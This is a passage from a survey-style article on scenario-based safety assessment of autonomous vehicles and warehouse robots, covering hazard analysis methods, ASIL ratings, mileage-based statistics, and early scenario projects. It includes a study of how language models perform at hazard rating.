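# Scenario-based safety assessment of autonomous vehicles and mobile robots

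## Hazards, scenarios and the systems being tested

Scenario-based safety assessment is a method for judging whether a vehicle or robot that moves without a human driver is safe enough to use. Engineers describe the situations the machine may meet as short episodes, test the machine or its software in a selection of them, mostly in computer simulation, and use the results to support a claim about its safety in service. The method builds on an older practice of listing the ways a machine could hurt someone and dealing with them one by one. It now matters for law as well as engineering. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems. The regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems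 pose no unreasonable risk.

### What the systems do

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated limits, without a person supervising. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of such systems in the EU, driving includes steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling the vehicle's intentions with lights or the horn, but not choosing the destination.

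The software does this work in a loop. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) divides it in the usual way into perception, planning and control. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction step estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering and braking. The loop repeats many times a second, each time in surroundings that the vehicle's own movement has changed. Some newer systems, called end-to-end, replace most of this chain with one neural network.

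A mobile robot is a robot that moves itself through a space shared with people or goods, such as a warehouse, a farm or a pavement. The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", which covers many kinds of machine. A mobile robot runs much the same loop as an autonomous car, usually at lower speed, but its surroundings are less orderly. A warehouse floor has no lanes to help the robot predict where a person will walk next, and people on foot do not signal before they turn.

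### Software without a complete specification

Conventional safety engineering depends on a written specification of what each piece of software should do. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, engineers identify the hazards, derive safety requirements from them, refine these for individual software components, and check each component against its own requirements. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that this procedure relies on complete requirements, which perception software lacks. For example, a definition of a pedestrian as an upright figure with two legs and a certain height could miss a child in a pushchair or a man carrying a mattress. Rules capture such a category only in part, and people rely on examples for the rest. Developers likewise train a network on examples instead of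 programming it from a definition.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data cannot substitute for the missing specification. A training set covers only the inputs in it, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many, including ones that nobody has seen. Dangerous cases are often rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them, and the data can become outdated after the developers stop collecting it. The training process cannot serve as a check either, because it fits the network to the same examples that would have to serve as the standard. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls the training data an "implicit specification" of what engineers want from perception, which is to detect everything that affects driving decisions and nothing else, but concedes that neither this goal nor the data is mathematically precise.

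The two authors also estimated what share of the standard's methods remains usable. ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods, and they scored the ones for verification (checking a design against its requirements, for example by inspection) and for testing, counting a "highly recommended" method double. Without a specification, about half of each group remains usable, even if engineers can read the software's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable network, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A perception network usually has neither a specification nor readable inner workings, a combination they did not score. The percentages reflect how strongly the standard recommends each method, not how much it improves safety, so they are best read as a rough indication of what is lost.

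End-to-end systems have not made safety assessment easier. According to *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), studies show that these models often rely on statistical patterns in their training data, so competence on familiar routes does not carry over to rare ones. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence for their safety still consists mostly of benchmark results.

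Engineers can, however, still specify much about how the whole vehicle should behave. For example, they can check whether the car hit a pedestrian even though nobody can fully define what a pedestrian is. This is a large part of the appeal of scenario-based testing, which judges what the vehicle does and does not require engineers to know what its neural network has learned.

### Harm, hazard and risk

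The basic vocabulary comes from general product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A broken foot is harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a loaded robot weighing half a tonne is a hazard even in an empty building. A person who walks into its aisle is exposed to the hazard.

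Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Frequency alone is therefore not a sensible way to rank a robot that bruises somebody's shin every month against one that might kill somebody once in a century. The guide breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the warehouse, these correspond to how often people enter the aisle, how often the robot fails to stop for one of them, and whether that person can still get out of the way.

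Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures have been taken. Suppose the warehouse owner caps the robot's speed and fits a scanner that triggers the brakes when anything comes near. Someone may still trip and fall into the robot's path, too close for it to stop in time. Every product has some residual risk, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The tolerable level depends on society's current values. For automated driving, the European Commission considers risk unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

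According to the ISO/IEC guide, "safe" means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, although the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards. The difference is slight for a bench saw, whose hazards people have had a long time to learn, but it may be most of the problem for a car in city traffic. Such a car can also cause harm when every part is working, for instance when low sun dazzles a camera and the software misses a cyclist, and a list of component failures will not contain that case.

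### Scenes, scenarios and simulation

A manufacturer first bounds the problem by stating the conditions in which the system is meant to work, including the roads or spaces, weather, speeds and other users. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). Automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, has a narrow ODD. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), it operates in parking areas at no more than 30 km/h. Even there, ramps, pillars, shopping trolleys and children vary in more ways than anyone could list.

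Engineers describe what happens inside an ODD in terms of scenes and scenarios. They used both words loosely until 2015, when Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues compared the competing definitions and proposed their own in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. Their definitions remain largely in use. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, has since adopted the terms.

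A scene is a snapshot of the fixed surroundings (including the weather and the light), everything that moves or could move, the state and abilities of each actor, and the relationships among them. A photograph of a junction, annotated with every vehicle's speed, is close to a scene. Ulbrich and colleagues note that a scene can be complete only in a simulated world. On a real road, every description comes from an observer with a limited view, and perception software of the time could not reliably distinguish a statue from a pedestrian standing still.

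A scenario is a sequence of scenes describing how the surroundings and the actors in them change over a short time. It begins with an initial scene, and actions and events lead from each scene to the next. For example, a car slows for a crossing, a cyclist rides over it, and the car moves off again. Many different sequences can follow from the same initial scene, and a scenario is one of them. There is no agreed length, but Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, estimate that a scenario typically lasts around ten seconds, based on their own experience.

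The meaning of "scenario" still varies between papers. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses the term only for a quantitative description and calls a verbal description a scenario class. More often, as in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026), the term covers every level of detail, from a sentence in plain language to a full set of numbers that a computer can run.

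Simulation means running a scenario in a computer model instead of on a road or a warehouse floor. The simulator sends the driving software a version of what the sensors would report in the current scene, receives steering and braking commands, computes the scene a fraction of a second later, and repeats. An engineer can therefore put the same car through a thousand slightly different versions of the cyclist at the crossing without endangering a cyclist. Ulbrich and colleagues call this arrangement closed-loop testing, because the software's response influences the scenes that follow. In an open-loop test, engineers present a situation and record the response, which does not affect later scenes. The difference matters for safety because a slightly late reaction may look harmless in isolation but still lead to a collision two seconds later. A scenario becomes a test case when engineers add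 pass-fail criteria, such as no contact with any road user.

### Two running examples

In the first example, a car under automated control, called the ego vehicle, holds its lane on a motorway at a steady speed. Another car moves from the neighbouring lane into the space ahead of it. Two numbers describe the moment the other car enters the lane. The gap is the distance from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the other car, and the closing speed is how much faster the ego vehicle is travelling.

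The ego vehicle must brake hard and at once when a car cuts in with a short gap and a high closing speed. If the gap is long and the car in front is faster, the two draw apart, and Riedmaier and colleagues regard such cut-ins as common events from which engineers learn nothing useful about safety. The European Commission's 2022 table of example events includes the cut-in and lists yielding, decelerating, stopping and following as the matching responses. Gap and closing speed leave out other factors, such as how abruptly the other car cuts in, whether the road is wet, and whether a lorry is close behind. They are still convenient, because engineers can measure them in recorded traffic and vary them in a simulator.

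In the second example, a warehouse robot carries a load along an aisle between tall shelving, and a person hidden from its sensors by the shelving steps into its path. The most important quantities are the robot's speed, its distance from the person when they appear, and the person's walking speed. The robot may have no chance to track the person beforehand, whereas the ego vehicle in the cut-in can usually track the other car for some time before it changes lane. The robot's speed before the person becomes visible therefore strongly affects the outcome.

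The European Commission's 2026 rules for valet parking include a similar case, a test in which a moving object, hidden or in plain view, crosses the car's path and creates a high risk of collision. The test description does not specify a distance or walking speed, so someone has to choose them.

### From test results to a claim about safety

Such choices need to be justified in a safety case. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. For the warehouse robot, braking tests, simulation results and incident records might support the claim that it is acceptably safe to work in one named building among trained staff. The safety case is also central to the UN's 2026 work on vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs'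 *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal for a global technical regulation that would require manufacturers to document a safety case, test virtually, on tracks and in the real world, and continue monitoring after deployment.

Salay and Czarnecki write that a traditional safety case for car software contains the hazards, the goals that address them, the requirements that follow, and the test results. They also mention an argument that the set of hazards and requirements is complete enough, which is much harder to supply than the rest.

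Riedmaier and colleagues define *U* as the set of all scenarios, with every parameter given a value, that the vehicle could meet in its ODD. Testing checks whether the vehicle satisfies its safety requirements in each member of a finite subset, *Û*. Because *U* is infinite, passing every test in *Û* does not prove that the vehicle would satisfy them in the remaining scenarios. Formal verification would prove this for all of *U*, but Riedmaier and colleagues judged in 2020 that it did not yet scale to systems this complex.

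In the cut-in example, an engineer could test ten thousand combinations of gap and closing speed, spaced so closely that every untested pair is near a tested one. The fatal case might still be a car towing a boat whose stern the perception software fails to recognise as part of a vehicle. Testing more combinations of the same two numbers would never reveal that failure. Any claim about safety on the road therefore depends on some reason to believe that the tested scenarios represent the untested ones. The central question of the field is what finite set of tests could justify a claim about situations that nobody has listed.

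## Hazard lists written by hand, up to about 2015

A small group who know the machine make a hazard list by going through a standard checklist. They note each hazard that applies, estimate its risk, choose a protective measure and estimate the risk again. The finished table records which hazards the manufacturer considered and what it did about them. The method works well when the group can foresee what the machine will do and what will happen around it.

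### Standard lists for machines and robots

ISO 12100, the general international standard on machinery safety, sets out the procedure. Designers first define the machine's limits, including its intended use, the misuse they can reasonably expect and the space it needs. They then look for hazards by type (mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, harmful substances, poor ergonomics) in every phase of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping. An annex lists typical origins of hazards beside their typical consequences, such as crushing for a part that moves towards a fixed one.

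Designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They remove the hazard if they can, guard against it if they cannot, and warn people about any risk that remains. For the warehouse robot, the speed cap comes first, then the scanner, then floor markings and staff training.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, did the same for personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things around a home or carry a person. Its list includes hazards that a lathe does not have, such as the robot losing track of its position, people not noticing it approach, and its software making a wrong decision. This last entry is much less helpful than the one about crushing. A designer can find every pinch point on a drawing, but "wrong decision" covers an enormous number of cases and does not help anyone find them.

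### Guide words and failure tables

Checklists contain only hazards that somebody has met before. To find new ones, engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. The team lists everything the system should do, then combines each function with guide words, such as "more" or "less", to find ways it could go wrong.

A US government study of lane centring, the function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, shows the scale of the work. In NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), commissioned by the US road safety regulator, analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions and obtained 153 malfunctions. Of these, 113 could endanger the vehicle, and the analysts grouped their effects into five hazards, such as steering too little to stay on the road. Two invented rows for the warehouse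 robot might look like this:

| Function | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake when the scanner detects a person | Less than intended | Robot brakes too gently | Load heavier than the software assumes | Robot hits the person before it stops | Weigh each load and limit speed to match |
| Brake when the scanner detects a person | Not requested | Robot brakes hard in an empty aisle | Dust on the scanner window | Load slides off and hits a bystander | Secure the load, monitor the window |

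Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from a US military standard of 1949, usually works upwards from the parts. For each part or function, engineers ask how it could fail, what the failure would do to the rest of the system, what might cause it, and whether anyone would notice in time. Many teams score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A team might give dust blocking one side of the robot's scanner 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 6 for difficulty of detection, for a total score of 216.

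The product is useful for deciding what to work on next but is a poor measure of risk. A rare failure that could kill (9 × 2 × 2) scores 36, the same as a fairly common one that bruises (3 × 4 × 3). FMEA is also little help with the person who steps out from behind the shelving, because no part of the robot has failed.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

The car industry combined these techniques with a rating scheme in ISO 26262, first published in 2011. The standard's hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) precedes hardware design. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes the steps. Engineers define the function, list its possible malfunctions, and combine each malfunction with the driving situations in which it might cause harm. They then rate each combination on three scales, which NHTSA reproduces from the standard.

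| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
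| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure is the probability of being in the situation, not the probability of the malfunction. Controllability is how well the people involved, usually the driver, can avoid the harm by reacting in time. The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but Schildbach's shortcut is to add the three numbers. If no rating is zero, a sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or any zero, gives "quality management" (QM), which means ordinary good engineering practice is enough.

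Suppose a car loses all braking at speed in ordinary traffic. Somebody may die (S3), drivers are in such traffic on almost every trip (E4), and the driver can do little about it (C3). The sum is 10 and the level is D. If the engineers rate the same failure in a situation drivers seldom meet, such as a steep mountain descent with a trailer, severity and controllability stay the same but exposure falls to E2, so the sum is 8 and the level is B.

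Each hazard takes the highest level it reaches in any situation, so this does not make the brakes a level B system. But a team that divides ordinary traffic into many narrow situations lowers the exposure in each one, and could lower the hazard's level without making the car any safer.

The level determines how much work the developers must do. For random hardware faults, Schildbach gives a target of 10 failures per billion hours at level D and 100 at levels B and C. Software does not wear out or fail at random, so for software the level determines how strictly the developers must specify, review and test it. Each component takes the highest level among the safety goals it serves, but if two sufficiently independent components can each meet a goal alone, they may be assigned lower levels.

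### A published example

Companies rarely publish these analyses, but Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) printed theirs in full in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. The vehicle is a truck that shields a road maintenance crew from traffic by following them, without a driver, along the hard shoulder of a German motorway at no more than 12 km/h. A person drives the truck to and from the site.

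Two of the rows concern sudden braking while a person is driving the truck in a convoy at up to 90 km/h. If the automation wrongly switches mode and brakes at 4 m/s², the team rates controllability for the vehicle behind as C2. If the truck brakes as hard as it can, the rating is C3, which raises the level from B to C. The team assumes the following driver is 35 m back, needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h that driver covers 37.5 m before touching the brake, which is more than the gap, and so would hit a truck that brakes equally hard. If the truck brakes at 4 m/s², the driver stops with about 20 m to spare.

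The analysis also changed the design. A fault that steered the truck out of the hard shoulder was first rated level D, which would have applied to the cameras, the control software and the steering. The team added a limit on the steering angle, so that a faulty truck would drift into the traffic lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The limit then needed level D, but keeping within the lane markings needed only level B. The team rated detecting people in the truck's path QM, reasoning that anyone can step away from a vehicle moving that slowly.

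This last rating would be hard to transfer to a narrow warehouse aisle. The ratings came from the participants' judgement and experience, except for a few exposure figures, such as how often vehicles stop on the hard shoulder in an emergency. Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds to make the analysis consistent, even for this slow and limited vehicle. They warn that relying on expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios and lead to unsafe systems.

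### Why the analysis fits driverless vehicles badly

Controllability ratings assume that somebody can take control, and ISO 26262 offers no clear guidance on rating controllability without a driver. The NHTSA study therefore used C3 for the two highest of the five levels of driving automation. All five lane-centring hazards came out at level D for every system from Level 3 upwards, where the system does all of the driving while it is active. They also came out at D for Level 2 systems whose drivers might have stopped paying attention. With an attentive driver, they ranged from B to D. If every hazard gets the top rating, engineers can't use the rating to decide which ones deserve the most work.

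HARA under ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. Hazards that arise without a malfunction now fall under ISO 21448. The lane-centring study explicitly excludes perception failures that occur while the electronics are working, such as those caused by poor lighting. This gap is often tolerable for driver assistance because the driver can see what the camera missed, but an automated driving system has no such backup.

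The number of situations is also a problem. NHTSA describes driving with four variables: four speed bands, six road types, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present. That makes 96 combinations, of which the analysts used 48. They could review 48 situations by hand, but the list omits rain, darkness, and cars cutting in. Ten more yes-or-no factors would turn the 48 situations into about 49,000, even without varying gaps or closing speeds.

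The least obvious objection is that an automated system's exposure to a hazard depends on how the system itself drives. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is clearly a hazard for a human driver, who expects the car to stop faster, and engineers can estimate exposure from how often people brake harder than 4 m/s². An automated system that detects the fault can slow down and leave a longer gap. If its developers have also designed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, it will rarely need more than 4 m/s² anyway.

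Exposure is therefore partly a result of the design, and using it as an input to the design risks circular reasoning. Likewise, if the warehouse robot slows down at every gap in the shelving, it will have fewer close encounters than a robot that does not, even in the same building with the same staff. Warg and colleagues add that a single exposure class does not reflect differences in time and place. The frequency of snow varies by month, and a system that can check the weather should not have to rely on an annual average.

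Engineers can deal with the lack of a driver by dropping controllability or applying it only to people outside the vehicle. It is harder to deal with the fact that exposure depends on how the vehicle behaves, because this undermines the idea that engineers can finish the risk assessment before they decide how the vehicle will drive.

### Starting from accidents instead of situations

Warg and colleagues propose replacing the list of situations with a budget for harm, which they call a quantitative risk norm. The developer defines classes of consequence, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and sets a maximum frequency for each. Less serious events, such as frightening a pedestrian by passing too close, can have their own classes. The developer then divides all possible incidents into types, according to who is involved and how fast the impact is, and gives each type a share of the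 budget. If *f*(*k*, *j*) is the frequency with which incident type *k* leads to consequence *j*, and *F*(*j*) is the limit for that consequence, the requirement is

*f*(1, *j*) + *f*(2, *j*) + … + *f*(*n*, *j*) < *F*(*j*) for every *j*.

Suppose the limit for moderate injuries is one per million hours of operation. In an illustration from the proposal, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the developer allows two such collisions per million hours, they account for 0.6 moderate injuries, and all other incident types together must stay below 0.4. The safety goal is then to keep these collisions below two per million hours, and the designers decide whether to achieve it with better brakes, better sensors or slower driving.

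This approach is attractive because developers can divide collisions into types so that every conceivable collision belongs to exactly one, whereas nobody can list every situation. However, developers must state openly how many deaths and injuries they will accept, which Warg and colleagues admit may be controversial. The distribution of deaths is also an ethical question. Warg and colleagues note that a norm would hardly be acceptable if it met its limit on deaths by allocating all of them to children because children are harder to avoid.

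A complete list of goals is also not evidence that a car meets them. Showing that slow collisions with pedestrians happen less than twice per million hours still requires knowing which situations cause them. The proposal moves this work from setting the goals to designing and checking the system, which seems the right place for it but does not reduce it much.

Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving*, keep the hazard list but change its contents. Their example is a system for German motorways at up to 130 km/h. They apply guide words to the vehicle's manoeuvres and to each stage of its software, and add words suited to perception, such as "non-existent" for when the software reports an object that is not there. They also ask which conditions in the surroundings would make each error dangerous.

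The next step is to draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes. In this tree, an error can pass upwards only if a stated condition, such as fog, holds. One resulting scenario makes the cut-in harder by combining conditions that might each be manageable alone, without any component having broken. Fog weakens the laser scanner, the change of light as the car enters a tunnel affects the cameras, and a much slower car moves in from the left, outside the view of the front radar.

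To rank such scenarios, Kramer and colleagues drop controllability and combine severity with an estimate of probability. They multiply the frequencies of the conditions by the chance that each one leads to an error. This works only if the conditions are independent. If snow and slippery roads each occur in 1% of hours, multiplication gives 0.01% for both together, but since snow makes roads slippery, the true figure may be nearer 1%. The method includes a search for common causes, and the estimate can be too low if the search misses one. If the risk is too high, the team can add redundancy, narrow the operational design domain, make the car drive more cautiously or seek changes to the road, and then repeat the analysis.

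Warg and colleagues object that an earlier version of this method still cannot show that the list of scenarios is complete. The objection is fair, but the two proposals serve different purposes. A risk norm limits how often slow collisions with pedestrians may occur, but it doesn't help a tester find them. The fault tree produces a specific scenario, a foggy tunnel, which a tester can build in a simulator without any assurance that it is the worst case.

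### Analysing control instead of failure

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as a problem of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and examine each command in the diagram. A command can be unsafe if the controller fails to give it when needed, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Analysts then look for reasons a controller might do this, including some that don't require a broken part, such as delayed information or a mistaken picture of the surroundings.

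In the warehouse, a central computer might send a robot into an aisle where someone is picking goods, because the picker's badge last reported a position ten seconds ago. The badge, the network and the robot all meet their specifications. An FMEA of the robot would probably miss this case, but an analyst using STPA would get to it directly by asking when "enter the aisle" would be an unsafe command.

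The lane-centring study used both HAZOP and STPA, which allows a rough comparison. STPA identified 48 unsafe control actions from six control actions. In one, the system switches itself off when it detects that the driver is not paying attention, which may leave nobody steering. The two methods' final hazard lists were still nearly identical. STPA added only the absence of any steering input, which the analysts decided an existing entry already covered. On this evidence, STPA's main benefit is a better account of how hazards arise, but one study of a fairly simple function is not enough to be sure.

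In *Systems Approach to Creating Test Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), Siddartha Khastgir's group at the University of Warwick extended STPA to produce test scenarios for automated vehicles. Each scenario recreates the circumstances that lead to an unsafe command, and the pass criterion is the safety constraint that the command would violate. In the warehouse example, the test would delay the badge signal by different amounts while a person stands in the aisle, and the robot would pass if it never entered the aisle.

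Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues pointed out in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014) that conventional methods start from the robot's task and so overlook hazards unrelated to it. An analysis of a delivery robot's functions, for example, could miss dogs, wet leaves or a child who wants to ride on it. Their method starts with a survey of the robot's surroundings. Analysts use guide words to identify the features, objects and living things the robot may encounter, then consider what could happen with each. The researchers tried the method in several small trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. It suits a known building, such as a warehouse, better than a city, because a team can walk around the building and write down what is there.

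### Language models as assistants

All of these methods take skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate parts of them. Khatun, Wagner and colleagues propose in *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (2025) that neural networks trained on accident data assign severity, exposure and controllability, and that fixed rules then determine the level. They give no test results. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues describe free software they built that uses language models to fill in parts of an STPA. They report high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had made for real systems.

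A larger test gave less encouraging results. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects, all about a vehicle that accelerates or applies torque when it should not. They gave nine language models the driving situation and asked for a description of the hazard, the people at risk, the three ratings and the resulting level. Another model scored the descriptions against the engineers' own, and on a sample its scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

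The models identified who was at risk almost perfectly but assigned integrity levels poorly. Their best score for the levels was 0.261, where 1 is perfect and every level counts equally, however rare. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 m ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers judged this simply controllable (C1), which gives level B, but the model's rating of C3 gave level D.

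That error was on the safe side, but others were not. On average, the nine models rated 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C as QM, meaning that no special safety measures were necessary. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. This is a serious failure in a safety tool because a reviewer may never look again at a hazard marked as unimportant.

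Wu and colleagues describe the hazard texts as plausible, but the best score for matching the engineers' account of how the hazard develops was only 0.200 out of 1. The test may be responsible for part of the mismatch. In one published example, the car is on a downhill road in the engineers' text, but the summary of the situation doesn't include a slope. The test also covers only one malfunction, and the models, including GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest. For now, the results support using language models to suggest hazards for engineers to consider, but not to rate those hazards.

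The tools can introduce hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool for safety analysis, treating the model, the software checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, instructions that change between runs, and a report emailed while the software is still flagging errors. The tool's code enforces a constraint for each hazard. Most are familiar record-keeping problems that a company could prevent with ordinary software, but this would not correct a wrong controllability rating.

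### What the lists are still used for

Hazard lists remain the normal way to deal with parts that break. Engineers still need to decide how reliable an automated car's brakes, steering and power supply must be. Even Warg and colleagues, who want to replace HARA for automated driving, would keep ISO 26262's criteria for preventing faults in design. Schildbach expected the standard's second and current edition, published in 2018, to deal better with systems that must keep working after a fault, as a driverless car must.

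The robot standards have changed more recently. A revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, took nearly eight years and absorbed a separate document on robots that work alongside people, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. It will extend the standard's scope from personal care robots to service robots in general, including commercial ones. It excludes industrial uses, so the warehouse robot would more likely fall under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

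The lists also supply material for tests. The lane-centring study ends with seven example scenarios, each combining a driving situation with a deliberate fault, to check that the car still meets its safety goals. NHTSA calls them a small fraction of the tests that may be necessary.

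## From counting miles to cataloguing scenarios, 2016 to 2020

Instead of choosing tests, a developer could drive its cars in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the rate of deaths this way would take at least hundreds of millions of miles. Engineers still cite this result as a reason for testing with scenarios.

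### The RAND calculation

Let *F* be the probability of a failure, here a death, in any one mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)^*n*. If this probability is only 5% for a car as dangerous as the average human driver, such a car is unlikely to pass the test by luck. The confidence level *C* is the remaining 95%:

*C* = 1 − (1 − *F*)^*n*

Solving for *n* gives ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*). Because *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so

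*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*.

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, *n* is −ln(0.05)/*F*, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

The required distance depends on the confidence level and on how many deaths occur during the test. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance falls to about 64 million miles if there are no deaths. A single death raises the distance for 95% confidence to about 435 million miles.

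Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions than whether a car is at least as safe as a human driver. A developer would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The last row of this table assumes that the car is 20% safer than a human driver and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

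| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show the rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

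A large fleet can measure its crash rate within a few years, but deaths are so rare that the same fleet would need five centuries for the bottom left cell. A safer car also takes longer to measure, because there are fewer crashes and deaths to count.

### Software changes and the reply from road mileage

The formula holds only if *F* stays the same for all *n* miles. A developer that rewrites its braking software halfway through has tested two systems, each for half the distance. According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), developers must repeat similar long-distance testing whenever they modify a system.

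If the RAND fleet of 100 cars received new software every month, it would drive about 1.8 million miles on each version. If nobody died in those miles, the formula would show with 95% confidence only that the version kills fewer than 164 people per 100 million miles, a limit 150 times the human rate.

Discarding all the earlier miles after a small change seems too strict. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, describes an alternative in which the writer and colleagues calculate how much crash-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from design and testing. Their later work also allows for changes to the car. The writer concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to be justified by something other than mileage.

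Defenders of road mileage can best reply by pointing to a long driving record. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo argues that it doesn't need to match the billions of miles people drive, because statistical significance depends on how many crashes the smaller group has and how far the two rates differ.

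Kalra and Paddock's own approximation supports this, since showing a 50% reduction in injuries takes roughly 16 million miles, a tenth of the distance needed to show a 20% reduction. On the problem of change, Waymo (2026) says that its results held steady while it unified its San Francisco Bay Area service and began serving airports.

This largely answers the objection for injuries, but not for deaths. Even 220.6 million miles without a death would fall short of the 275 million needed. Results for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta and estimates that a typical driver would have had 1.2. A driver with that average would have none about 30% of the time. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

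The bigger difficulty is that Waymo collected these miles after it had removed the drivers, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to remove the drivers.

### PEGASUS and the layers of a scene

The German research project PEGASUS aimed to produce safety evidence before release. According to TaaS News' *Daimler tests automated driving as a part of the PEGASUS project*, the project began in January 2016 on the initiative of the federal economics ministry, with 17 partners including carmakers, suppliers and universities. It ended in June 2019. BASt, the German federal highway research institute, describes the project's example system as a "motorway chauffeur", which does all the driving while the person does something else but can ask them to take over.

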